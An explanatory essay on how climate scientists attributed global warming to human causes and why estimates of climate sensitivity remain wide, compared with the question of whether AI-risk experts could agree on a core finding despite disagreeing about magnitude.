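# Agreement on the Cause of Global Warming, Disagreement on Climate Sensitivity, and the Comparison with AI Risk Expertise

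## The questions of cause and magnitude in climate science and in AI risk

Global warming is the rise in the Earth's average surface temperature since the second half of the nineteenth century. Researchers usually measure it against the average for 1850–1900, the earliest period with reliable readings from enough of the world, and they average recent temperatures over a decade or more to reduce the effect of single hot or cold years. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), a yearly update of the main climate statistics, reports that 2016–2025 was 1.26°C warmer than that baseline. Climate scientists agree that people caused this warming, but they are much less sure how much more will follow from a given amount of carbon dioxide. Experts on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also disagree widely about how large the danger is, and the climate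 case raises the possibility that they could still agree on something important.

### How added carbon dioxide warms the planet

The Earth absorbs sunlight and sends energy back to space as infrared radiation, and over time the two flows balance. Without an atmosphere to trap heat, they would balance at an average surface temperature of about −19°C. The actual average is about +14°C, and in *Runaway Climate*, Hansen (2026) attributes the 33°C difference to the greenhouse effect.

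The greenhouse effect comes from a few gases, mainly water vapour, carbon dioxide and methane, which absorb infrared radiation rising from the surface and re-emit it in all directions. Air gets colder with height, and cold air radiates less than warm ground. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research, explains in its glossary, *Annex VII* (2021), that the radiation escaping from high, cold layers therefore carries away less energy than the surface would have emitted directly. When carbon dioxide increases, less energy leaves than arrives until the surface warms enough to restore the balance.

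Scientists measure the initial disturbance as a radiative forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by a factor such as added carbon dioxide. In *Summary for Policymakers*, the short version of the IPCC's 2021 report on physical science, Allan, Arias and colleagues estimate the forcing from all human activity at 2.72 watts per square metre in 2019 compared with 1750, with a range from 1.96 to 3.48. This is a net figure because greenhouse gases increase the forcing, while aerosols (fine particles, many of them from burning fuel) reduce it by reflecting sunlight and altering clouds.

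How far the temperature rises depends on feedbacks as well as on the forcing. Feedbacks are changes caused by warming that affect the energy balance and so increase or reduce the original warming. Without them, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by a bit more than 1°C, according to *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’* (Hausfather, 2018). Two feedbacks increase that warming, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice leave a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight. More low cloud would reflect sunlight and cool the surface, while a rise in the height of high cloud would trap more heat, and modellers find the net effect of clouds hard to estimate.

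The climate also fluctuates without any outside influence, which is called internal variability. During an El Niño, for instance, the surface of the tropical Pacific warms and global temperature rises for a year or so before falling back. Volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun's output are also natural, but they act on the climate from outside. Any explanation of a century of warming has to allow for both internal variability and these outside influences.

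### The cause of past warming and the size of future warming

Attribution means estimating how much each possible cause contributed to an observed change, and stating the confidence in that estimate. For the warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, Allan and colleagues attribute a likely 0.8 to 1.3°C to human influence, with a best estimate of 1.07°C. Within that human total, the main greenhouse gases added between 1.0 and 2.0°C, while aerosols and other human factors offset up to 0.8°C. The sun and volcanoes account for between −0.1 and +0.1°C, and internal variability for between −0.2 and +0.2°C. Researchers produce these estimates by comparing the observed warming with the patterns that physics predicts for each cause.

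More recent estimates support the same conclusion. Of the 1.26°C of warming observed for 2016–2025, Forster and colleagues attribute 1.24°C to people, with a range from 1.0 to 1.5°C. The top of that range is higher than the observed warming because natural factors may have cooled the planet slightly, offsetting some of the warming people caused.

Climate sensitivity concerns an imagined experiment. Take the air as it was before industry, with about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide, double that to 560, hold it there and wait. The warming that has built up once the climate settles is the equilibrium climate sensitivity, or ECS. The wait would be long, hundreds or even thousands of years according to the Met Office's *What is ‘climate sensitivity’?*, because the oceans respond so slowly. In its simplest form the quantity is a fraction:

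ECS = F / λ

Here F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, and λ is the extra energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, after feedbacks are included. If λ is half as large, the planet must warm twice as much to regain its energy balance.

A companion measure, the transient climate response (TCR), is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. It is lower than the ECS because the ocean is still taking up heat at that point. Allan and colleagues find that the ocean has absorbed 91% of the energy the climate system has gained in recent decades. Hausfather notes that the IPCC's previous assessment gave likely ranges of 1 to 2.5°C for the TCR and 1.5 to 4.5°C for the ECS. The TCR is the better guide to warming within a lifetime, but people usually mean the ECS when they speak of an argument about climate sensitivity.

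Scientists cannot measure climate sensitivity directly, so they estimate it from climate models, the temperature record and traces of ancient climates. Carbon dioxide has not yet doubled from its preindustrial level of 280 parts per million. In 2025 it stood at 425.6, roughly halfway to 560. Other gases and aerosols were changing at the same time, and the oceans are still warming in response to the gases already in the air.

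Attribution concerns the warming over a real period, which instruments have measured, and all the factors that contributed to it. Sensitivity is about how much warming a single gas would cause in a hypothetical future, which is unknown. The two questions still share some physics, because the same feedbacks helped shape the past century's warming. Showing that the answer about cause can hold while the answer about sensitivity remains open therefore requires an argument beyond the definitions.

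The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* call it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. The current best estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The IPCC assigns a fixed probability to the term "likely".

That second range, for the warming from one doubling of CO2, is narrower than it used to be, but its ends are still 1.5°C apart. That gap is larger than all the warming people had caused by 2025, which Forster and colleagues estimate at 1.37°C.

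### The body behind the two answers

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 to give governments regular assessments of climate science. It now has 195 member countries and does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer as authors (IPCC, 2024). They read the published literature, judge how certain each conclusion is and draft reports, which thousands of other experts then review. One working group covers physical science, another covers the effects of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and a third covers ways of limiting it. The reports may describe what different policies would lead to, but they do not tell governments which to choose. A seventh round of assessment began in July 2023 and has not yet produced its results, so the 2021 figures for sensitivity remain the official ones.

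*Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024) argues that the IPCC's authors are not a like-minded group. The team of social scientists behind the study attended twelve meetings of lead authors and carried out more than 200 interviews. In their account, the IPCC is not a traditional "epistemic community", a group of experts who work from a shared body of knowledge. It deliberately picks authors from different regions and disciplines, and reaches agreement by letting them argue. If that is right, agreement inside the IPCC is stronger evidence than agreement within a single school of thought. It also means that a field whose experts disagree can produce joint findings, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes for the same in AI.

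### General-purpose AI and its risks

General-purpose AI means AI systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different settings, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A program that only plays chess does not qualify. In 2023, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific account of these systems, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

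Malicious use, or misuse, means deliberately using AI to do harm. People may use it to run scams, manipulate opinion, break into computer systems or seek help with biological and chemical weapons. Fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images made with AI are well documented, although systematic data on how common and how serious they are remains limited. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

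Malfunctions can cause harm without anyone intending it. Some are ordinary failures of reliability, as when someone acts on a system's wrong answer. The most extreme is loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Much of the public argument about AI and human extinction concerns this possibility.

Systemic risks arise from the spread of AI through society, even where each system does what its user wants. Bengio and colleagues cover two, the effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The first edition of their report, in 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They left these out of the second edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of what AI can do, so the list reflects a choice of scope, and others would choose differently.

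No single discipline covers AI risk. A virologist may know a great deal about the danger from engineered pathogens but have no special knowledge of employment, and a computer scientist who builds the models may know little about either. It makes sense to count as an expert anyone with a record of serious work on what general-purpose AI can do, the harms that may follow, or ways to prevent them, and to ask which of these kinds of expertise each question requires. Climate science is also divided among disciplines, but physical scientists supply its main answers on both cause and magnitude. The proper counterpart to AI risk as a whole would be all three IPCC working groups together, including the economists and policy researchers.

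The *International AI Safety Report* had contributors with a wide range of views. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has warned that the technology could wipe out humanity; Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has argued that AI is better understood as a normal technology; and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other AI companies were among the reviewers. According to a disclaimer at the front, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer or adviser. People can take part in an assessment without agreeing with every finding in it, so a list of contributors is poor evidence of consensus.

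### The question for AI

The questions of cause and magnitude also apply to AI, though how well they fit varies by risk. Fraud comes closest to the climate pattern, because investigators can show that criminals used AI in particular scams while the total damage remains highly uncertain. However, showing that a criminal used AI does not show that the crime would have failed without it, and attribution in climate science depends on that comparison with a world without the cause.

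Experts are in a worse position on loss of control in its full sense, because there is no past catastrophe whose causes they could weigh. They can only ask about the future, and they often disagree about whether loss of control will happen at all, whereas climate scientists studying climate sensitivity disagree about the size of a response they know exists.

AI risk also has no agreed equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide. Climate sensitivity measures the warming, in degrees, from that doubling, so estimating it doesn't require predicting how much people will emit. A forecast of harm from AI usually has to include a guess about what companies and governments will do, and the harms, from lost jobs to deaths, have no common unit.

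These obstacles make it hard to put a number on AI risk, but they don't obviously prevent experts from agreeing on something less precise. In climate science, nearly all the relevant experts accept a core set of findings, although they disagree about related quantities. The finding that people have warmed the planet is useful because it excludes explanations a reasonable person might once have believed, namely that the sun or a natural fluctuation was responsible. Almost everyone would accept that AI could do harm, but that statement is too vague to be of much use. Is there a finding about AI as informative as the one about warming, on which experts can agree while still disagreeing about how likely or how large the harm is?

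## How scientists established that humans caused the warming

Scientists can't observe a world where people never changed the atmosphere, so they simulate one. A climate model is a computer program that applies the physics of air, ocean, ice and land to a grid covering the globe. Modellers run it with every known influence on the climate, then with only the sun and volcanoes changing. *Human Influence on the Climate System* (Eyring, Gillett and colleagues, 2021), the IPCC's chapter on attribution, compared both sets of runs with the temperature record. On every continent, the observed temperatures fell within the range of the runs that included human influences. The runs without those influences were cooler than the temperatures observed in recent decades everywhere except Antarctica.

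A match of this kind is suggestive, but it can occur for the wrong reasons. A model that overestimates both the warming from greenhouse gases and the cooling from aerosols may still produce the right total. Researchers therefore test the pattern of the warming as well as its size.

### A fingerprint for each cause

A fingerprint is the pattern of change in space and time that physics predicts for one cause. Modellers find it by running a climate model in which one influence, such as greenhouse gases, changes and the rest stay fixed. Each run also produces its own random fluctuations, as the real climate does, so they repeat the run from slightly different starting points and average the results. This largely cancels the fluctuations and leaves the response to the chosen influence.

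The patterns differ because the causes act in different places and over different periods. Carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough to spread around the globe, and its concentration has risen steadily for decades. Aerosols wash out within days or weeks and stay closer to the factories and power stations that emit them, so they offset more of the warming over land than over the ocean. A large volcanic eruption cools the surface abruptly, and the effect fades over several years. The sun's output follows a cycle of about 11 years and also changes slightly over longer periods.

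Some of these differences are visible in the temperature record. The Northern Hemisphere cooled relative to the Southern until about 1975 and has warmed relative to it since. Eyring and colleagues cite research that attributes the reversal to a weaker aerosol effect combined with greenhouse warming of the large northern continents. Changes in the sun's output would not obviously produce such a reversal.

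### Fitting the fingerprints to the observations

The next step is to find out how much of each fingerprint the observations contain. The usual method is a linear regression:

y = Σ βᵢxᵢ + ε

Here y is the observed change, a long list of temperatures for different periods and often different places. Each fingerprint xᵢ is the matching list that models predict for one cause. The scaling factor βᵢ multiplies that fingerprint to give the best fit, and ε is internal variability, which accounts for the part of y that the scaled fingerprints don't explain.

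Suppose the models simulate 1.5°C of warming from greenhouse gases, and the best fit has a scaling factor of 0.8. The analyst then attributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2°C to greenhouse gases. The size of each contribution comes from fitting the models' patterns to the observations, and the models mainly supply those patterns. A model that simulates too much warming therefore gets a scaling factor below one.

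Internal variability makes the fit uncertain, so each scaling factor has an interval. When the whole interval lies above zero, chance alone is unlikely to explain the resemblance between the fingerprint and the observations, and researchers say they have detected the cause. If the interval also includes one, the modeled response is about the right size, and researchers can attribute part of the observed change to that cause. The models overpredict the response if the interval lies entirely below one and underpredict it if the interval lies entirely above one. When the interval contains both zero and one, the data are as consistent with the full predicted effect as with no effect.

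The equation has to include all the plausible causes at once. An analyst who left out the sun, for example, might attribute to greenhouse gases some warming that the sun had produced. The method also assumes that the combined effect of several causes, such as greenhouse gases and aerosols, equals the sum of the effects each would have alone. Eyring and colleagues judge that this assumption generally holds for large-scale quantities such as global temperature.

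Analysts then subtract the fitted fingerprints from the observations and check whether the remainder looks like internal variability. They compare its variance with the variance in control runs, which are long simulations in which no outside influences change. If the remainder is too large, the equation may omit a cause, a fingerprint may have the wrong shape, or the model's climate may fluctuate less than the real one. The last error is the most dangerous, because underestimating internal variability makes the uncertainty intervals too narrow and can produce a false detection.

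Eyring and colleagues report that 13 recent models gave broadly consistent estimates of how much warming people had caused when the analysis used one fingerprint for all human influences and another for natural ones. When the analysts separated greenhouse gases from the other human influences, the estimates no longer all agreed, and detection failed more often for aerosols than for greenhouse gases. Emissions of both rose together for much of the twentieth century, so a fit can combine more greenhouse warming with more aerosol cooling and leave the total almost unchanged. The estimate of the total human contribution is therefore more certain than the estimates of its parts.

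### Hasselmann's method and the first detections

The statistical framework came from Klaus Hasselmann, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. In the 1970s, modellers tested whether carbon dioxide had changed the simulated climate by examining thousands of grid points one at a time. Neighbouring points tend to warm and cool together, so the tests were not independent and their combined results were hard to interpret. Hasselmann proposed in 1979 to test the whole global pattern as a single object, as Santer, Bonfils and colleagues (2019) recount in *Celebrating the anniversary of three key events in climate change science*.

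Testing the whole pattern works only if the analyst knows roughly what to look for. A global dataset contains thousands of numbers, most of which fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the signal, and a test for any kind of change would be unable to detect the signal amid that noise. Scientists narrow the search by using physics and models to predict the pattern beforehand.

Hasselmann (1993), in *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change*, then worked out the most sensitive way to search. Let g be the predicted pattern and C the covariance matrix of natural variability, a table of how strongly each measurement fluctuates and how far the measurements fluctuate together. The analyst reduces all the observations to one number by giving each a weight and adding them up. The weights that make the signal in that number as large as possible relative to the noise are

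f = C⁻¹g

In the simplest case, where the measurements fluctuate independently, this means dividing each part of the predicted signal by its natural variance. Suppose a model predicts 2°C of warming in the Arctic and 1°C in the tropics, and natural fluctuations have a standard deviation of 2°C in the Arctic and 0.5°C in the tropics. The variances are then 4 and 0.25, so the weights are 2/4 = 0.5 for the Arctic and 1/0.25 = 4 for the tropics. The tropics get eight times the weight of the Arctic, even though their predicted warming is half as large. With these optimal weights, the signal is about 2.2 times the noise, compared with about 1.2 times if the two regions were weighted by their predicted warming.

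Some later researchers skipped this optimisation. It needs a good estimate of C, which is hard to get, and Eyring and colleagues note that the gain in detection can be small.

The first applications to real data followed within a few years. *Detection of anthropogenic climate change using a fingerprint method* (1995) estimated natural variability from 134 years of instrument readings and two 1,000-year simulations, and compared the result with 570 years of evidence of past climates. It put the probability that the recent surface warming was natural at less than 5%, with the caveat that this figure depended on an uncertain estimate of the variability. *Detecting greenhouse-gas-induced climate change with an optimal fingerprint method* (Hegerl, von Storch and colleagues, 1996) applied the same approach to trends in surface temperature.

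*A search for human influences on the thermal structure of the atmosphere* (Santer, Taylor and colleagues, 1996) compared observed temperatures at different heights with the patterns that models predicted from carbon dioxide, sulphate aerosols and ozone loss. The resemblance grew between 1963 and 1987, and the researchers thought human activity was likely to be partly responsible, though they stressed that many uncertainties remained. The IPCC's wording was similarly cautious at the time and grew firmer with each later report. Hasselmann received a quarter of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Nobel Prize Outreach's *Klaus Hasselmann* lists methods for detecting human influence on the climate among his achievements.

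### A cooling stratosphere above a warming surface

Temperature changes at different heights are some of the clearest evidence against the sun as the main cause of the warming. The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where weather happens. The stratosphere, which contains the ozone layer, begins above it at roughly 10 to 15 kilometres. A brighter sun would warm both layers, since ozone absorbs sunlight in the stratosphere and the ground absorbs most of the rest.

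Added carbon dioxide warms the troposphere by making it harder for heat to escape from below. It cools the stratosphere because its main effect in the thin air there is to help the air radiate heat to space. Satellites have measured the temperature of both layers since the end of 1978 by picking up microwaves from oxygen molecules, and they have recorded warming in the troposphere and cooling in the stratosphere.

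Santer, Painter and colleagues (2013), in *Human and natural influences on the changing thermal structure of the atmosphere*, tested whether natural causes could have produced this pattern. They took the human fingerprint from a large set of models and looked for it in satellite data for 1979–2012. Most earlier studies had compared such fingerprints only with internal variability. They also compared it with simulated natural changes going back to the year 850, which included much larger volcanic eruptions and solar changes than any in the satellite record. This made the test harder to pass, but they still found the human signal in every case.

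None of the main natural patterns in the simulations combined lasting warming of the whole troposphere with lasting cooling of the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions temporarily produce the opposite pattern. Their particles absorb radiation, which warms the stratosphere for about two years, and reduce the sunlight reaching the ground, which cools the troposphere for up to a decade. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the observations resembled the human fingerprint less for a time. The sun's output showed little or no trend over the satellite era, so it contributed little to the warming in those decades, regardless of its fingerprint.

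Ozone loss helped cool the lower stratosphere, the part that scientists have studied most, although a popular version of this argument attributes all stratospheric cooling to carbon dioxide. Industrial chemicals destroyed much of the ozone there, and the air cooled because less ozone was left to absorb sunlight. Eyring and colleagues consider it extremely likely that this loss was the main cause of the cooling there between 1979 and the mid-1990s. The cooling then levelled off as the ozone layer stabilised. People caused the ozone loss too, so the pattern is still evidence of human influence, but it is weaker evidence about greenhouse gases than the popular version suggests.

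Greenhouse gases account for more of the cooling higher in the stratosphere. One analysis that Eyring and colleagues assessed found that human influences had cooled the upper stratosphere by about 2 to 3°C between 1979 and 2015, with greenhouse gases responsible for two thirds and ozone loss for one third. Volcanic eruptions and the solar cycle had only short-lived effects there. Hewitt's *Stratospheric cooling* describes later research, led from the University of California, Los Angeles, that also attributed the cooling of the middle and upper stratosphere to human-made greenhouse gases.

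Climate models generally overestimate warming in the upper tropical troposphere, by at least 0.1°C per decade from 1979 to 2014, according to Eyring and colleagues. Part of the excess arises because simulated sea surfaces warm too much, and some researchers suspect that certain models are too sensitive to carbon dioxide. This weakness concerns how fast one region warms, and it does not make natural causes a better explanation for the pattern.

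Santer, Bonfils and colleagues found a strong human fingerprint in 40 years of satellite data from the troposphere alone. In two of three datasets, the fingerprint had reached five times the level of natural noise by 2005, a threshold that particle physicists use for announcing discoveries. The third had reached it by 2016.

### How much each cause contributed

Surface temperature has the longest record, and the IPCC used it to divide the warming among its causes. Eyring and colleagues give the following estimates for 2010–2019 compared with 1850–1900.

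| Contribution | Best estimate (°C) | Range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed warming | 1.06 | 0.88 to 1.21 |
| All human influence | 1.07 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Greenhouse gases | none given | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Aerosols, ozone and land use | none given | −0.8 to 0.0 |
| Sun and volcanoes | none given | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| Internal variability | none given | −0.2 to +0.2 |

The figure of 1.07°C is an average from three studies with different methods. One fitted fingerprints from the newest models and got 1.11°C. Another used estimates of radiative forcing in a much simpler model, adjusted to match the temperature record, and got 1.06°C. The third used a statistical method to narrow the spread of model simulations with observations and got 1.03°C. A separate group of IPCC authors got similar results from estimates of radiative forcing and climate sensitivity, as did some purely statistical analyses that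 used no climate model.

The IPCC set the range by taking the lowest and highest values from the three studies, 0.89 and 1.30, and widening them to the nearest tenth of a degree. Each study gave a range meant to hold with 90% probability, but the IPCC called the combined range only "likely", a weaker grade, because the studies might share mistakes. For instance, the models could all lack some source of internal variability, and most of them used the same uncertain histories of emissions and eruptions.

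The range for greenhouse gases is twice as wide as the range for all human influence because temperature measurements constrain the total much more tightly than its parts. In the regression, more warming from greenhouse gases can be offset by more cooling from aerosols and the other human factors. If greenhouse gases contributed 1.8°C, those factors must have cooled the planet by roughly 0.7°C, and if greenhouse gases contributed 1.2°C, they must have cooled it by only about 0.1°C.

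Forster and colleagues applied the same three methods to newer data for their 2026 update. Their estimate of human-caused warming for 2016–2025 is 0.17°C above the IPCC's figure for 2010–2019. As a check, they also recalculated warming for 2010–2019 with the newer data and got results close to the IPCC's. Their central estimate of warming from greenhouse gases alone is above 1.5°C for the latest decade and above 1.6°C for 2025, but other human influences, mainly aerosols, have offset part of this warming. They estimate that human-caused warming is now increasing by 0.27°C per decade (range 0.2–0.4°C). Greenhouse gas emissions are at a record high, and the cooling from aerosols is weakening.

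Single years still depart from the human-caused trend. The observed temperature was 0.06°C below it in 2022, 0.15°C above it in 2024, and only 0.02°C away from it in 2025.

### Can models be trusted on internal variability?

Every detection study compares a signal with an estimate of natural noise, and that estimate comes largely from the same models that supply the fingerprints. Global instrument records cover about 170 years, long enough for a 70-year natural cycle to repeat only about twice, and the human influence on temperature overlaps with any such cycle. If the real climate has large, slow swings that the models lack, the intervals around the scaling factors are too narrow, and some of the warming credited to people could be natural. Hasselmann wrote in 1993 that much of the debate over detection was about the size and structure of natural variability.

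The residual test can identify models whose climates fluctuate too little from one decade to the next, but it is weak for slower swings, because the record is short and the fit may already have attributed a slow swing to one of the fingerprints. Researchers therefore also use tree rings, corals, ice cores and other traces of temperatures from before instrumental records began.

That evidence is mixed. One comparison that Eyring and colleagues discuss found that the largest 51-year trends between 850 and 1850 were almost identical in reconstructions and simulations. Another found good agreement on ocean temperatures from decade to decade, but over centuries the models underestimated the variance by at least a factor of ten. A tenfold error in variance makes the typical swing about three times too small. Some of the missing variation may be a response to outside influences, such as slow changes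 in the Earth's orbit, in which case it would not count as internal. Eyring and colleagues still describe agreement among the studies as low, and the objection is strongest here.

To explain the observed warming, a natural swing in the climate would have to be larger than those in the most variable models and also resemble the greenhouse fingerprint. Eyring and colleagues compared the observed warming with changes over 170-year stretches of control runs from 45 models. In the five models with the largest fluctuations, unforced changes approached half of the observed warming. Those models may well exaggerate natural variability, since some recent models vary more over several decades than reconstructions of the past suggest. Their largest natural swings also have a different geographical pattern from the warming that outside influences produce.

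Ocean measurements provide a check that depends much less on simulated variability. A fluctuation that warmed the surface by drawing heat out of the ocean should leave the ocean cooler, but the ocean has gained heat. The planet as a whole is taking in energy faster than it loses it, and Forster and colleagues find that this energy imbalance rose from 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 to 1.04 in 2006–2025. A natural change in clouds could in principle heat both the ocean and the surface by letting in extra sunlight. But anyone who proposes this must also explain what cancelled the warming that physics predicts from the added greenhouse gases.

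Between 1998 and 2012, surface warming seemed to slow to 0.05°C per decade, and almost none of the models of the time reproduced the slowdown. Better sea temperature data and better coverage of the Arctic later raised the figure to between 0.12 and 0.14°C, which is within the range of the simulations. Eyring and colleagues conclude that internal variability, especially in the Pacific, and changes in solar and volcanic activity had offset part of the human-caused warming. Heat continued to build up in the ocean during this period, and rapid surface warming then resumed. Internal variability can therefore considerably alter the trend over a decade or two, and simulations suggest that its influence remains substantial over periods of up to 30 or 40 years, but the attribution estimates cover well over a century.

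Critics can also object that a match between models and the observed warming is partly circular, because some modellers adjust their models to reproduce that warming. Only two of the 13 models used in the recent fingerprint studies were adjusted this way, and on average the adjusted models warmed no differently from the rest. The adjustments also target the global average, so they have little effect on the patterns in space and time that many of the studies rely on.

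Two studies estimated that internal variability warmed or cooled the planet by at most about 0.1 to 0.2°C between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019. The IPCC's range of −0.2 to +0.2°C is slightly wider to allow for errors that neither study had covered. To have caused even half of the observed warming, internal variability would have had to contribute about 0.5°C, more than twice the upper end of that range.

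## How climate sensitivity is estimated and why the range is wide

Scientists calculate climate sensitivity from the planet's energy balance. Suppose a radiative forcing ΔF warms the planet by ΔT. The imbalance ΔN between the energy arriving and the energy leaving is then

ΔN = ΔF + λΔT

Here λ is the net feedback parameter. It is the λ of the simpler formula given earlier, except that the energy a warmer planet loses to space now counts as negative. Once the climate settles, ΔN is zero. For the forcing F from doubled carbon dioxide, this gives

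ECS = −F/λ

*The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, puts F at 3.93 watts per square metre. It calculates λ by adding up its parts, starting with the Planck response, the extra radiation that any object gives off when it gets hotter. For the Earth this is 3.22 watts per square metre for each degree. If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3.93 / 3.22 = 1.2°C of warming. Feedbacks make λ less negative, which increases the warming. The last column below shows 3.93 divided by the running total of the contributions.

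| Response to warming | Contribution to λ (W/m² per °C) | Very likely range | ECS with this row and those above (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck response | −3.22 | −3.4 to −3.0 | 1.2 |
| Water vapour and the temperature profile of the air | +1.30 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Snow and ice cover | +0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Clouds | +0.42 | −0.10 to 0.94 | 3.4 |
| Vegetation and gases other than carbon dioxide | −0.01 | −0.27 to 0.25 | 3.4 |

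In this table, clouds add 0.9°C of warming and snow and ice add 0.5°C, even though clouds contribute only slightly more to λ. This is because clouds come after snow and ice in the table, and a feedback of a given size causes more warming when the others have already brought λ closer to zero. If the two rows were swapped, clouds would add about 0.6°C, and snow and ice would add 0.8°C.

### Why the upper tail is long

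The same arithmetic makes high values of climate sensitivity hard to rule out. Sensitivity is calculated by dividing by λ, so an error that moves λ toward zero changes the result more than an equal error away from zero. The full sum for λ is −1.16, with a standard deviation of 0.40. If λ is −1.56, the sensitivity is 2.5°C, 0.9°C below the central value of 3.4°C. If λ is −0.76, the sensitivity is 5.2°C, 1.8°C above it. At the ends of the very likely range for λ, −1.81 and −0.51, the sensitivity is 2.2°C and 7.7°C.

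Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, wrote the relation in terms of f, the fraction of the Planck response that feedbacks cancel:

ECS = ECS₀ / (1 − f)

ECS₀ is the warming without feedbacks, about 1.2°C. With the IPCC's later values, f is 1 − 1.16/3.22 = 0.64. Roe and Baker considered the long tail an inevitable result of how the climate system works and argued that better knowledge of individual feedbacks would do little to remove it.

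Hannart and colleagues (2009) disagreed. Using Roe and Baker's own assumptions, they found that narrowing the spread in feedbacks narrows the spread in sensitivity almost proportionally. The IPCC's numbers support this finding, since halving the standard deviation of λ to 0.20 shrinks the range from 2.5–5.2°C to 2.9–4.1°C. If the uncertainty in λ follows a bell curve and F is fixed, the probability of a sensitivity above 4.5°C falls from about 24% to about 8%. The formula does produce a tail of high values, but research on feedbacks and other kinds of evidence can shorten it.

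The transient climate response has a much shorter tail because the ocean keeps taking up heat, which limits surface warming much as extra radiation to space would. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues represent this uptake with a term κ of about 0.84 watts per square metre per degree, so that TCR = F / (κ − λ). The central value is 3.93 / 2.00 = 2.0°C. Moving λ by 0.40 in each direction gives 1.6°C and 2.5°C, because the denominator stays well away from zero. Even a very high equilibrium sensitivity would therefore have a limited effect on warming over the next few decades.

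### What each line of evidence contributes

The calculation from feedbacks is one of the IPCC's four lines of evidence. In the table, "likely" means a probability of at least two in three, and "very likely" means at least nine in ten.

| Evidence | Central estimate of ECS (°C) | Likely (°C) | Very likely (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of individual processes | 3.4 | 2.5 to 5.1 | 2.1 to 7.7 |
| Instrumental record | 2.5 to 3.5 | above 2.2 | above 1.8 |
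| Past climates | 3.3 to 3.4 | below 4.5 | above 1.5 |
| Relations across models | 2.4 to 3.3 | none given | 1.5 to 5.0 |
| All combined | 3 | 2.5 to 4.0 | 2.0 to 5.0 |

Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty in process studies. Low clouds over the subtropical oceans have been especially hard to model because they are far smaller than the grid boxes of a climate model, so modellers represent them with approximate rules that differ from model to model. The IPCC therefore also used satellite observations and detailed simulations that calculate the clouds' motion directly. From these it concluded that low cloud over those oceans decreases as the sea warms, letting in more sunlight. It judged that clouds as a whole are very unlikely to reduce warming, and its uncertainty about the cloud feedback was about half that of its previous assessment.

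This approach depends on finding all the important feedbacks and adding them up correctly. It also treats F and λ as unrelated. In climate models, errors in the two tend to offset each other, and allowing for this would narrow the range by 14%. The IPCC kept the wider range because nobody had firmly established a physical reason for the link.

**The instrumental record.** Scientists can also rearrange the energy balance and put in measured changes:

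ECS = F × ΔT / (ΔF − ΔN)

Between 1850–1900 and 2006–2019, the world warmed by 1.03°C, the forcing rose by 2.20 watts per square metre and the energy imbalance rose by 0.59 watts per square metre. Doubling CO₂ produces a forcing of 3.93 watts per square metre, so the estimated sensitivity is 3.93 × 1.03 / (2.20 − 0.59) = 2.5°C, with a range from 1.6 to 4.8°C.

The forcing is the least certain of these numbers, mainly because nobody knows precisely how much aerosols have cooled the planet. The same warming would imply a sensitivity of 3.6°C if aerosol cooling were half a watt per square metre stronger than the central estimate, and 1.9°C if it were half a watt weaker.

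The value of λ also depends on where the warming happens, which climate scientists call the pattern effect. Since about 1980 the western tropical Pacific has warmed strongly while the eastern part has cooled. Warm water in the west heats the air high above the tropics. Over the cooler east, this warm air acts as a lid, trapping moisture near the surface and helping reflective low cloud to form. The planet has therefore shed heat more easily than it probably will once the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean catch up. In one climate model with a true sensitivity of 5.0°C, applying the formula to the simulated historical period gave only 1.8°C.

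When Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues corrected for the pattern effect using observed sea temperatures, the central estimate rose from 2.5 to 3.5°C and the upper end of the range from 4.8 to 13.8°C. A correction based on fully simulated warming gave 2.7°C, with an upper end of 5.9°C. The lower end barely changed in either case. The instrumental record is therefore good evidence against a very low sensitivity, but it does little to limit how high sensitivity could be.

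**Past climates.** The Earth has responded to large changes in carbon dioxide before, over periods long enough for the oceans to adjust. At the height of the last ice age, roughly 20,000 years ago, the world was 5 to 7°C colder than in preindustrial times. In a warm period about three million years ago, carbon dioxide was at 350 to 425 parts per million, close to today's level, and the continents were nearly where they are now. Researchers estimate the temperature change and the forcing for such periods, then divide the temperature change by the forcing.

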